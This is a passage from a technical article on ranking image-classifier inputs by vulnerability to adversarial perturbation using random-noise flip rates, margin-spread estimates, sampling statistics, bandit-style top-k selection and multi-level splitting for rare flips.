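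The collapse that Ren and colleagues describe limits how strong the noise can be. Once it begins, inputs already in the dominant class almost never flip and the others nearly always do, so the screen ranks inputs by class instead of by distance. You can check for this by comparing the pooled labels of all the noisy copies with the labels of the clean inputs. If one class has gained a large share from all the others, the noise is too strong.

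### Cubes, balls and clipped pixels

Uniform noise in a cube, in a ball or on a sphere gives nearly the same ranking in high dimensions if the scales match. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, 99% of a ball's volume lies within 0.15% of its surface, so ball and sphere noise are practically the same. In *n* dimensions, noise of length *r* has a standard deviation of about *r*/√*n* per coordinate. Cube noise of half-width *a* has a typical length of *a*√(*n*/3), which is 32*a* for CIFAR-10. The standard Euclidean test radius of 0.5 corresponds to a half-width of only about 4/255, so noise drawn from that ball is a very weak screen.

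Sutton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the shape of the noise matters little. They trained networks on images with added noise, drawn either from a cube of half-width 0.1 or from a ball of radius 3.2. Noise vectors from the two have the same typical length. The test accuracies of the two versions differed by at most two percentage points on all nine class pairs.

The choice of noise distribution can seem to matter more when comparisons fix the maximum change instead of the standard deviation. With a limit of 16/255, Wang and colleagues found that Gaussian noise changed 4.7% of a ResNet-18's predictions, Laplace noise 4.9% and uniform noise 2.8%. These rates probably differ because the noises had different scales. When the change to each pixel is limited to *a*, noise that moves each coordinate by either +*a* or −*a* is a good choice because it has the largest possible standard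 deviation, 1.73 times that of uniform noise.

Clipping noisy pixels to the valid range causes more problems than the shape of the noise distribution. A black pixel can then only stay black or become brighter. With uniform noise of half-width *a*, its average change is *a*/4 instead of zero, and the standard deviation of that change falls from 0.58*a* to 0.32*a*. Very dark and overexposed images therefore receive less noise than others and look less vulnerable than they are.

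The shift in the average can be worse. Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, 600 of them black, and the classifier's boundary is flat and depends equally on the brightness of every pixel. Clipping then moves every noisy copy toward greater brightness by 600 × (*a*/4) / 28, or about 5.4*a*, which is more than nine noise scales. Nearly all the copies may flip if the wrong class lies on the brighter side, and almost none will if it lies on the darker side. Real boundaries seldom depend so evenly on brightness, but clipping still needs some care when images have large black or white areas.

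Sutton and colleagues did not clip the noisy images before classifying them, which keeps the noise symmetrical but tests the network on values that no real image contains. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, clipped theirs. An owner who only wants a ranking can usually leave the values unclipped. Anyone sending images to a remote service has to clip them, because ordinary image files can't hold values outside the range. These files also store only whole brightness levels, so rounding removes noise smaller than half a level.

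### Noise with a pattern

The noise so far has the same variance, *s*², in every direction. Most of it is wasted, since only the component perpendicular to the boundary can change the label. If the noise varies more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix *C*, the variance of that component is *u*ᵀ*Cu*, where *u* is again the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. Concentrating the noise in directions that networks are sensitive to can therefore produce many more flips for the same length. Han and colleagues give the corresponding variance formula for many classes.

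Co and colleagues showed how large the gain can be by testing two kinds of procedural noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures such as marble or clouds. Perlin noise interpolates between random gradients on a grid, and Gabor noise adds up many small striped patches at random positions. Each has only four adjustable parameters. The researchers added 1,000 patterns of each kind to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. For comparison, they used 10,000 random patterns that moved every pixel value up or down by the full 16 levels.

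| Error rate of the network Inception v3 | Random | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pattern | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| Worst pattern | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |
| Images misclassified under at least one pattern | 46.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |

The network's error rate without noise was 22.3%. A typical random pattern raised it by less than 5 percentage points, and a typical Perlin pattern raised it by 35. The attack uses only the top label, so it can also be used to screen a remote service.

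For ranking, the results on single images matter more. Co and colleagues measured each image's sensitivity as the share of noise patterns under which the network misclassified it. Most images were either very sensitive or hardly sensitive at all. Within each network, sensitivity to Gabor noise and sensitivity to Perlin noise had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92, so the choice between these two textures would barely change the ranking. But these correlations include images that the network misclassified even without noise, which probably score high under both textures. A screen leaves such images out, and the correlation among the rest could be lower.

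Patterned noise ranks inputs by boundary distance less faithfully than ordinary noise does, and its flip counts don't reveal this. With ordinary noise, the useful component has the same standard deviation for every input, so the flip rate orders inputs by distance. With patterned noise, that component's variance, *u*ᵀ*Cu*, depends on which way the nearest boundary faces. An input at distance 0.2 whose boundary responds mainly to fine detail can rank below an input at 0.4 whose boundary responds to broad stripes. The list is still useful to someone worried about that kind of disturbance.

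Confining the noise to a small subspace helps only if the subspace contains the sensitive directions. Random subspaces, like those Fawzi and colleagues searched, give no benefit on average, because the smaller share of *u* in the subspace exactly offsets the greater concentration of the noise. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a better subspace, which has seven dimensions out of 784 and was found without computing any derivatives. Removing those seven dimensions from adversarial changes eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random dimensions eliminated almost none. If the effect is proportional to the drop in score, about two thirds of the squared length of *u* lies in the subspace, and noise restricted to it could be eight to nine times shorter for the same flip rate. The result is for small changes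 and, according to the paper, needs replication across more random seeds.

Wang and colleagues learn the noise distribution itself. A small network produces the weights, centres and spreads of several Gaussian distributions. The program draws noise from this mixture at low resolution, enlarges it to the size of the image and squeezes it into the allowed range. Training adjusts the distribution so that the noise causes as many errors as possible. The table shows what share of a ResNet-18's correct predictions on CIFAR-10 each kind of noise changed.

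| Noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Learned, same for all images | 2.5% | 8.9% | 26.8% |
| Learned, varies with the true label | 4.4% | 13.5% | 35.1% |
| Learned, varies with the image | 1.3% | 5.0% | 15.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 65.1% | 93.7% | 99.95% |

The training evidently doesn't find the worst distribution. Noise that may vary with the image could also be the same for all images, so at its best it should do at least as much damage as noise that has to be the same, yet here it does less. Learning the noise also requires gradients, so anyone with only remote access can't do it. An owner can train the noise once and then screen any number of inputs with forward passes alone. Noise that is the same for all images is preferable for this screening, because if each image gets its own noise, a high flip rate may mean only that the training found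 better noise for that image.

### What to record

The flip rate discards most of the network's output, so a copy that almost crossed the boundary counts the same as one that hardly moved. The table shows what five possible scores reduce to when the margin changes linearly with the input and there is one rival class. In the table, *q* is a chosen flip rate and *c* is the size of the most extreme of *N* standard normal draws, about 2.5 for *N* = 100.

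| Score | Output needed | Value on a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Labels | Φ(−*D*/*s*) |
| Smallest noise scale with flip rate *q* | Labels | *D* / (−Φ⁻¹(*q*)) |
| Mean drop in the margin | Scores | 0 |
| Lowest margin, as a fraction of the original margin | Scores | 1 − *cs*/*D* |
| *s* × margin / standard deviation of the margin | Scores | *D* |

Only the first two work when a service returns nothing but labels. The flip rate is the simpler of the two and has a long history. *An Explainable Adversarial Robustness Metric for Deep Learning Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Dong and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier stability measure that counted label changes over 100 noisy probes. The flip rate can't rank the large group of inputs that never flip.

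The smallest sufficient noise scale avoids those ties by raising the noise until each input reaches a chosen flip rate, *q*. This takes more computation because every input needs copies at several scales, and inputs farther from the boundary receive stronger noise, so curvature distorts their scores more. Ren and colleagues use a score of this kind, which they call escape noise, with *q* set to 50%, but they add most of their noise to the network's hidden layers instead of the input. For input noise, 50% is too high, because no amount of noise reaches that rate when there is a single flat boundary. The recorded scale then marks where curvature, additional classes or collapse begins to dominate the flip rate. Setting *q* between 1% and 5% gives a score that follows boundary distance more closely. Ren and colleagues found that escape noise hardly changed during training while the network's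 confidence rose steadily, which suggests that scores of this type contain information that the margin does not.

Among the scores that need logits, the mean drop in the margin is the least useful. Zero-mean noise raises and lowers a linear margin equally on average, so the mean drop is zero however close the input is to the boundary. Any mean drop comes from curvature or from changes in which rival class has the highest logit.

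The lowest margin seen reflects an input's distance from the boundary, but it is measured in units of score, which distorts the order of the inputs. For example, an input with a margin of 1 and a slope of 2 is 0.5 from the boundary, and with *s* = 0.1 and 100 copies its lowest margin will be about 0.5. An input with a margin of 2 and a slope of 5 is closer, at 0.4, but its lowest margin will be about 0.75, so it looks safer. Dividing each lowest margin by the input's original margin gives 0.5 and 0.37, which restores the right order. This ratio still depends only on the most extreme copy, so it is noisier than a score that uses all 100.

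### Distance from the spread of the margin

The standard deviation of the margin uses every copy and doesn't need a single flip. Near the input, the margin changes approximately linearly:

margin(*x* + *n*) ≈ margin(*x*) + ∇·*n*

where ∇ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input. By the same calculation as for a linear classifier, the standard deviation of the noisy margin, σ, is *s*‖∇‖ and the boundary distance is margin/‖∇‖. Substituting σ/*s* for the length of the gradient gives

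*D* ≈ *s* × margin / σ

Every quantity on the right comes from forward passes. If an input has a margin of 2.0 and noise with *s* = 0.01 spreads that margin by 0.087, the estimated distance is 0.01 × 2.0 / 0.087 = 0.23. This noise has a half-width of about 4.4/255, and the boundary is 23 noise scales away, so a flip rate would be practically zero. With 50 copies, the sampling error of the estimate is about 10%.

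This removes the conflict between needing noise strong enough to cause flips and needing noise weak enough to stay where the margin is nearly linear. The formula is closely related to the estimators of Han and colleagues, who compute the gradient with a backward pass. Their more accurate version predicts the flip rate from the average margin of the noisy copies instead of the clean margin, which accounts for the average effect of curvature. The clean margin is the right one for estimating the distance from the clean input to the decision boundary, though the two margins hardly differ when the noise is weak.

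With several classes, each rival needs its own calculation, but this takes no extra forward passes because one pass returns all the logits. The class with the second-highest logit may not have the nearest boundary. If one rival is behind by 1.0 with a slope of 2 and another is behind by 1.5 with a slope of 5, their boundaries are at distances of 0.5 and 0.3, so the second rival's boundary is closer. Agarwal and colleagues use the same idea in their Noise Sensitivity Score. For each rival class, they divide the logit gap by the rate at which it closes along the direction of an attack, then keep the smallest positive result. They get these rates from derivatives rather than from the spread under noise, which is used here.

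The margin can still be computed if a service returns probabilities instead of logits, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. But if the service rounds the probabilities to 1.000 for the top class and 0.000 for the rest, the margin can't be recovered, and only the label-based scores remain.

The estimate assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate from the input to the boundary. If the margin is nearly constant around the input and drops steeply further out, σ is small and the estimated distance is far too large. In a decision tree, or after a step that rounds its input, weak noise may not change the output, and the formula then gives an infinite distance. Stronger noise reaches past such flat regions, but curvature then adds to the spread of the margin. For Gaussian noise and a quadratic margin, the variance gains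 a term that grows with *s*⁴, which makes the estimated distance too small.

Running the screen at two noise scales reveals both problems. If doubling *s* doubles σ, the margin is close to linear over that range. If σ grows much faster or slower, the flip rate at a larger scale is the safer score, because it counts actual label changes and doesn't rely on extrapolation.

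## How many noise samples a reliable ranking needs

Flip rates and margin spreads are estimated from a limited number of noisy copies, so both vary by chance. Measuring one flip rate to within a tenth of its value can take ten thousand copies or more, but a few hundred are often enough to tell which of two inputs flips more often. A screen that picks the 500 most vulnerable inputs out of 10,000 can stop sampling most inputs after a few dozen copies, because they are clearly safe by then.

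### Measuring one flip rate

Each noisy copy either flips or doesn't, so the number of flips in *N* independent copies follows a binomial distribution. If the true flip rate is *p*, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

With a flip rate of 2% and 100 noisy copies, the standard error of the measured flip rate is 1.4 percentage points. Using four times as many copies halves the error. For a given flip rate, the error doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so 100 copies give as precise an estimate for a large photograph as for a small digit image.

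Smaller flip rates take more copies to estimate with the same relative error. For a flip rate *p*, *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard deviation of a single draw, divided by its mean, as √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so the number of copies needed grows like 1/*p*. A standard error of one tenth of the flip rate takes about 100/*p* copies, which is 10,000 for a flip rate of 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

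Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, without knowledge of *p*, that the measured flip rate misses the true one by *t* or more with a probability of at most 2exp(−2*N**t*²). Under this bound, getting within one percentage point with 95% probability takes about 18,400 copies, compared with 750 under the binomial standard error for a flip rate of 2%. Hoeffding's inequality requires more copies because it also has to cover flip rates near 50%, where the variance is largest. A Chernoff bound, 2exp(−*Np*ε²/3) for a relative error of ε, uses *p* and requires about 2,200 copies for the same precision at a 2% flip rate.

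The Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the highest flip rate at which the chance of seeing so few flips still exceeds a chosen small probability, and its lower limit is the lowest rate at which the chance of seeing so many does. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that these limits are the tightest possible without adding randomness, although they are still somewhat cautious. After two flips in 100 copies, the 95% interval runs from 0.24% to 7.0%, a factor of 29. On a flat boundary, this corresponds to distances between 1.5 and 2.8 noise scales, a factor of less than two.

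If no copy flips, the upper limit is the flip rate at which (1 − *p*)^*N* equals 5%, or about 3/*N*.

| Copies, none of which flip | 95% upper limit on the flip rate | Smallest distance this allows, flat boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1.9 noise scales |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.7 noise scales |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3.4 noise scales |

With a hundred times the computation, the screen can certify less than twice the distance. Finding no flips in 100 copies is weak evidence in any case. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose method *ProCerDCL* checks whether compiling a network for faster execution changes its predictions, point out that if a failure has a 1% probability on each draw, 100 draws will miss it about 37% of the time.

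### Putting two inputs in the right order

Suppose that two inputs have flip rates *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger, and that each gets *N* copies with its own noise. The difference between the measured rates has a mean of *p* − *q* and a variance of [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/*N*. The order comes out right when this difference is positive. For that to happen with a given probability, the mean must lie *z* standard errors above zero, which gives

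*N* ≈ *z*² [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

with *z* = 1.645 for 95%. The table applies this to two inputs at distances of 0.20 and 0.25 from flat boundaries.

| Noise scale | Flip rates | Copies of each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003% and 0.00003% | 88,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.3% and 0.62% | 280 |
| 0.14 | 7.7% and 3.7% | 185 |
| 0.2 | 15.9% and 10.6% | 220 |

In the first row, the closer input flips about three times in 88,000 copies and the other almost never does. The normal approximation behind the formula is rough for such small counts but not far off, since a 95% chance of seeing the closer input flip at least once takes 95,000 copies. Doubling the noise scale from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the number of copies needed by more than 99%. Beyond 0.1 that number hardly changes, so 0.1 is preferable to stronger noise because curvature distorts its results less.

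Inputs at nearly equal distances take many more copies to rank. For distances of 0.20 and 0.21 at a noise scale of 0.1, the formula gives 4,500 copies of each. Few users should use that many, because two such inputs are almost equally vulnerable and their order hardly matters.

The margin-spread score, which estimates distance from how widely noise scatters the margin, needs fewer copies. A standard deviation measured from *N* normal draws has a relative error of about 1/√(2*N*), and the clean margin has no sampling error. The logarithms of the two estimated distances differ by ln(0.25/0.20) = 0.223 on average, with a standard error of 1/√*N*. The required count is therefore (1.645/0.223)², or about 55, at any noise scale where the margin is locally linear. If the margin isn't linear all the way to the boundary, the distance estimate is biased, and more copies don't correct the bias.

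Running 280 noisy copies takes as much compute as four or five twenty-step PGD runs on the same input. Someone who has the gradients could run PGD instead, so the flip rate is practical for them only if most inputs get far fewer than 280 copies.

### Picking the top *k*

If stronger tests can be run on only 500 of 10,000 inputs, the screen only has to determine which inputs belong in the top 500. Statisticians study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. Each input is an "arm", running one noisy copy is a "pull", and a flip gives a reward of 1. In the fixed-confidence version, the procedure determines when to stop and must return the correct *k* arms (here, *k* = 500) with probability at least 1 − δ.

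Successive elimination is the simplest such procedure:

1. Run the same number of new copies for every undecided input.
2. Compute an upper and a lower limit for each flip rate.
3. Drop an input if its upper limit is below the lower limits of at least *k* others. Put it on the final list if its lower limit is above the upper limits of at least *n* − *k* others, where *n* is the total number of inputs.
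4. Repeat with the inputs that remain.

Ignoring a slower-growing term, the procedure needs on the order of log(*n*/δ)/Δ² copies to decide which side of the cut an input belongs on. The gap Δ is the difference between the input's flip rate and the nearest flip rate on the other side. The total number of copies is roughly proportional to the sum of 1/Δ² over all inputs. Equal sampling has to give every input as many copies as the input with the smallest gap needs. If 1,000 inputs have a gap of one percentage point and 9,000 have a gap of six, elimination needs about an eighth as many copies as equal sampling.

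No rule could reduce the number of samples much further. In *The Simulator*, Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) studied the search for a single best arm with a moderate error probability and normally distributed payouts. They proved that any method needs at least on the order of the sum of 1/Δ² pulls, even if it knows the complete list of average payouts and only has to work out which arm has which. They also showed that if all the other arms are equal, the best arm itself needs on the order of log(*n*)/Δ² pulls, because with fewer the method can't distinguish it from the luckiest of the others.

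LUCB, which Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari, Auer and Stone published in 2012, concentrates the sampling on the cut. Each round samples the input on the provisional list with the lowest lower limit and the input off the list with the highest upper limit. It stops once the second limit exceeds the first by less than a chosen tolerance. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) puts the number of samples it needs within a factor of log(*n*) of the minimum, and *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) still uses the single-winner version to choose between decision rules. For a neural network, elimination in large rounds is usually a better fit, because a graphics processor runs hundreds of copies at once and sampling two at a time leaves most of it idle.

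The formula for the limits matters more than the choice between these rules. Suppose a screen of 10,000 inputs computes limits in ten rounds, and all 200,000 upper and lower limits must hold together with 95% probability. Each limit may then have only a one in four million chance of failing. Separating an input that flips on 6% of its copies from one that never flips takes about 8,400 copies with Hoeffding limits, but only about 700 with limits based on the binomial distribution. Voráček explains that the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size for common events, but to the sample size itself for rare ones.

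An ordinary 95% interval has a new chance to fail each time someone checks it, so the allowed error has to be divided among the checks. Voráček gives a way to do this for sampling with no fixed end. The screen computes new limits only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies, and after 2^*j* copies it allows a failure probability of α/(*j*(*j* + 1)). These allowances total at most α however long the sampling continues. If α is 5%, the allowance at 1,024 copies is 0.045%. Li and colleagues use similar limits in a single test that stops as soon as it determines whether a failure probability is below a threshold. In searches for the largest noise at which a network's label stays stable, an older method that runs a family of tests needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws.

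### A cheaper version without the guarantee

A few misses are acceptable in most screens, so they don't need limits that hold for all 10,000 inputs at once. A simple alternative is to run 50 noisy copies of every input, drop the inputs with no flips, and run another 450 copies of the rest. If 8,000 of the 10,000 inputs have flip rates of 0.1% or less, the first round removes at least about 7,600 of them. The screen then takes at most about 1.6 million forward passes, instead of the 5 million needed to run 500 copies of every input.

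Discarding inputs that show no flips in the first 50 copies saves work but misses some vulnerable inputs. An input with a flip rate of 6% has a 4.5% chance of showing no flips in 50 copies, and one with a flip rate of 10% has a 0.5% chance. But if the cut is at a flip rate of 2%, the rule discards 36% of the inputs at the cut. The first round therefore needs at least 3/*p* copies, where *p* is the flip rate at the cut. A small trial run can provide an estimate of *p*.

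Researchers who certify networks with noise save computation in similar ways. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) samples in stages of growing size and stops sampling an input once an upper limit suggests it will fail certification. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a small first sample to choose how many samples each input gets in total.

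Finding only some of the vulnerable inputs, perhaps to see what they have in common, is easier still. If 500 of 10,000 inputs are vulnerable and 50 examples will do, a random subset of about 1,000 should contain enough. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* shows that a subset of this order is sufficient in general. In *Exploring k out of Top ρ Fraction of Arms in Stochastic Bandits*, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018) report that finding any 50 vulnerable inputs instead of the exact top 50 reduces the number of samples needed by at most a factor of ρ*n*/*k*, where ρ is the vulnerable fraction. That factor is 10 in this example.

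Selection also inflates the flip rates at the top of the list. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have a true flip rate of 2% and each gets 100 copies. About 15 of them will show six or more flips, at least three times the expected number, and these will top the ranking. Measuring the selected inputs again with new noise gives flip rates without this bias. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), on protecting image-matching systems from evasion, similarly chooses a class with one set of noisy copies and estimates its probability with another.

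### Using the same noise for every input

A screen can draw one set of noise vectors and add the same set to every input. This takes no extra computation, and it cancels some of the sampling error in the ranking, because if the vectors happen to point towards one stretch of boundary more often than expected, they do so for every input whose boundary faces the same way.

Sharing noise helps most when the two inputs' boundaries are flat, parallel and face the same way. Any noise vector that pushes the farther input across its boundary also pushes the closer one across, so the farther input can never show more flips, and one vector that flips only the closer input is enough to rank the pair correctly. For the inputs at 0.20 and 0.25, a 95% chance of a correct ranking takes about 180 copies at a noise scale of 0.1 and 55 at 0.2, compared with 280 and 220 with separate noise. With the margin-spread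 score, the sampling errors of the two inputs cancel completely. Sharing noise makes no difference when the boundaries are at right angles.

The drawback is that the remaining errors are correlated. An unlucky set of vectors can make a whole group of similar inputs seem more vulnerable than they are, such as all the cats near the boundary with dogs. The limits used in successive elimination still hold, because dividing the allowed error among them doesn't require the inputs to be independent.

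### Ties and repeatability

With 100 copies, an input with a flip rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no flips, and all inputs with no flips tie at zero. If fewer than *k* inputs flip, a sorting program fills the rest of the list in dataset order, which is sometimes grouped by class. Using more copies reduces the ties but takes a lot of compute. Slightly stronger noise takes less, and a user with access to the logits can break the ties with the margin-spread score, which comes from the same forward passes.

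A split-half test shows how much of a ranking is due to chance. The user divides each input's noisy copies into two halves, with different noise vectors in each, and ranks the inputs separately with each half. If the two sets of flip rates correlate at *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of 2*r*/(1 + *r*) between two full runs. A split-half correlation of 0.6 implies 0.75 for the full run, and raising that to 0.9 would take three times as many copies as the full run used.

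Comparing the two top-*k* lists is a useful second check, because a few inputs with very high flip rates can produce a high correlation by themselves. Two random lists of 500 from 10,000 inputs share about 25. A large overlap means that repeating the screen would select similar inputs, though they may not be the most vulnerable ones. If the noise is so strong that predictions collapse onto one class, for example, the two halves can produce almost identical rankings that sort the inputs by class.

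### The counts that researchers use

Published sample counts range from 20 to 100,000 per input, mostly because the researchers had different goals. Zhang and colleagues used 100 noisy copies per image in PRBench, which is plenty for comparing whole models. The ordinary ResNet-18 has an average flip rate of 2.36% at half-width 8/255 over about 9,500 correctly classified images, and the standard error from the random noise is less than 0.02 percentage points. One of the training methods they tested uses only 20 copies per image.

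For single images, 100 copies are much less reliable. The benchmark also reports the share of images that keep their label on at least 99% of copies, and an image with a true flip rate of 2% passes that test about 40% of the time. The results still show that the flips are unevenly distributed. About 5.0% of the correctly classified images flipped on more than 10% of their copies, 6.5% on more than 5%, and 10.2% on more than 1%. So at least 47% of all the flips came from 5% of the images, and the true share is probably much higher. For this model, 100 copies are enough to find most of the 500 images with the highest flip rates, but a list of 2,000 would be mostly images that flipped once or never.

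Han and colleagues, who wanted an accurate flip rate for each input, found that plain sampling took about 10,000 copies per input to converge for small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This fits the 100/*p* rule for a flip rate of 1%. With a ResNet-18 on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, 50 images took almost 20 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 images would take about 66 hours, or just under two hours with 280 copies of each. Han and colleagues' own estimators use gradients to avoid most of this computation.

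The figure of 100,000 comes from randomized smoothing, a method that replaces a classifier with a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The method guarantees that no change to the input shorter than a certain radius can alter the vote. For Gaussian noise, the usual radius is *s*·Φ⁻¹(*p*_A), where *p*_A is a lower limit on the probability of the winning class. This is the same as the flat-boundary formula, but it holds here for boundaries of any shape because it describes the vote and not the original network. According to Voráček, the standard practice is 100,000 copies with a failure probability of 0.001. If all the copies agree, the certified radius is 3.8 noise scales, compared with 1.5 for 100 copies. He also observes that ten copies may already show that an input can't be certified, in which case the other 99,990 are wasted. A ranking doesn't have to guarantee anything about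 any single input, so it doesn't need this many copies.

Zhao's 2025 survey lists fifteen lines of work on estimating how often noise changes a prediction, and related measures. Six use plain sampling, usually with a Hoeffding or Chernoff bound on the estimate's error. Others use the network's internals. For example, PROVEN encloses the output between two linear functions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to those, and another method uses gradients to steer the sampling. Four use multi-level splitting, alone or with plain sampling. The survey is mainly about measuring probabilities accurately, which is harder than ranking inputs, so its methods are most useful for the few inputs worth examining more closely.

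### When flips are too rare to count

If the noise represents a real sensor's noise, its scale is fixed, and the flip rate may be one in a billion. Multi-level splitting can estimate such rates by breaking one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted this method to neural networks.

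The method uses the margin to measure how close each noisy copy is to flipping. For uniform noise it works as follows:

1. Draw *N* noisy copies and compute their margins.
2. Find the level that the lowest 10% of the margins fall below. If it is less than zero, use zero instead.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of copies below the level.
4. Discard the copies above the level and refill the set to *N* by duplicating the survivors at random.
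5. Spread the duplicates out by giving each one *M* small random moves. A copy makes a move only if it stays within the noise range and its margin stays below the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new set. Stop when the level reaches zero, or when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, in which case the program reports zero.

Suppose an input has a margin of 2.0 and its noisy margins have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the boundary is flat, the input lies five noise scales from it, and the flip rate is about 3 in 10 million. The first six levels are about 1.49, 1.07, 0.76, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.10. The seventh is zero, where about 29% of the copies have flipped. The estimate is therefore 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 in 10 million, and no step required estimating a probability below 10%.

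The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the rarity. According to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, this reduces the samples needed from 100/*p* to about *N* × |log₁₀ *p*|, a figure that excludes repeated moves between levels. The version by Webb and colleagues takes *N* × *M* forward passes per level. With their main settings of *N* = 10,000 and *M* = 1,000, the example above takes about 70 million passes. Plain sampling would need about 350 million for a 10% standard error, so the gain is modest here, but it is far larger for rarer flips. The CIFAR-10 image at distance 0.23, which has a flip rate of 3 in 10³⁷ at half-width 8/255, would take 37 levels and 370 million passes.

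They first tested the method on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had written 500 conditions for this network, and exact verification had shown that 172 of them can be violated. Splitting found violations for all 172 and found none for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

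Next they estimated flip rates under uniform noise for ten test images, using networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each estimate took a few minutes, while drawing 5 billion plain samples took about twenty. The two methods agreed wherever flips were common enough for plain sampling to work. For MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while CIFAR-10 needed more. For a larger network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, they cut *N* to 300 to fit in memory, and the estimates still agreed with those from 5 million plain samples. Keeping a larger share of copies at each level, such as 25% or 50%, biased the estimates unless *M* was large.

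Splitting can in principle rank inputs that all tie at zero in an ordinary screen. In an experiment on robust training, Webb and colleagues tracked 50 MNIST images down to a minimum flip rate of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁹, and found that the rates differed widely between images. But splitting takes 370 million forward passes for one CIFAR-10 image, about as much compute as six million twenty-step PGD runs, which makes it impractical for screening a dataset to find inputs to attack.

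The method also needs the margin, so it can't work on a service that returns only labels. It depends on the margin falling gradually as inputs approach an error. If the wrong class fills a narrow pocket surrounded by high margins, the early levels discard the copies nearest to it and the final estimate omits the pocket. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that errors may occupy too little of the noise range for the method to find.

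Importance sampling is the main alternative when flips are rare. It draws noise from a distribution that produces more flips, then weights each flip to correct for the change. Bai and colleagues centre this distribution on the most probable error. If there are several separate error regions, they use one centre for each, because leaving one out can ruin the estimate. For Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, the most probable error is also the nearest one. The method therefore requires finding the nearest error first, which is the problem the noise screen was supposed to help with.

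## Finding vulnerable positions inside an input

A high flip rate identifies a vulnerable image but not the sensitive parts of it. Random noise can also rank positions within a single input, such as pixels, image regions or words, by how sensitive they are. This helps someone aim an attack at a few pixels, or learn whether dirt on a camera lens would do more harm in one place than another. One design adds noise to one region at a time, and the other adds noise everywhere and then identifies which coordinates moved the margin.

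### Noise in one region at a time

Divide the image into regions, add noise to one of them, leave the rest unchanged, and record the response over *N* copies. Then do the same for every other region. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of its perpendicular unit vector *u* that lies inside the region *R* affects the score. Call that part *u*_R. The flip rate is then

Φ(−*D* / (*s*‖*u*_R‖))

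A 32-by-32 colour image splits into sixteen 8-by-8 blocks of 192 values each. If all the blocks matter equally, ‖*u*_R‖ is 1/4 for each, so noise in one block must be four times as strong as noise over the whole image to flip as many copies. For an image 0.23 from the boundary, a flip rate of 2% requires noise with a half-width of about 50/255 over the whole image, or about 200/255 in one block. Noise that strong pushes more than a third of the block's values out of the valid range.

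Measuring the spread of the margin avoids this problem because the label doesn't need to flip. Noise in region *R* gives the margin a standard deviation of σ_R = *s*‖∇_R‖, where ∇_R is the part of the gradient inside the region. The shortest change within *R* that flips the label has length of about *s* × margin / σ_R. If the margin is 2.0 and noise with *s* = 0.01 in one block spreads it by 0.022, an attacker who can alter only that block needs a change of length about 0.9.

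With 50 copies for each of the 16 blocks, the screen takes 800 forward passes. Each block's σ_R then has a sampling error of about 10%, which is usually small enough to rank two blocks correctly if one is 25% more sensitive than the other. Flip counts from the same 50 copies would be nearly useless, since a flip rate of 2% produces one flip on average.

If the gradients are available, one forward and backward pass gives the slope of the margin for all 3,072 values at once. Summing the squared slopes in each block gives the same ranking with no sampling error. The pass takes about as much computation as three forward passes, less than 1/250 of what region-wise noise needs. Region-wise noise is worth using when the gradients are unavailable or useless, or when the user wants to know what happens if a region changes a lot. A gradient describes only very small changes, whereas filling a block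 with random pixels tests directly whether the classifier can work without it.

### Noise everywhere at once

Adding noise to the whole image lets every copy provide some information about every coordinate. For each coordinate *i*, multiply its noise by the resulting change in margin, average over the copies, and divide by the noise variance:

*ĝ*_i = (1 / *N**s*²) Σ_j *n*_ij · [margin(*x* + *n*_j) − margin(*x*)]

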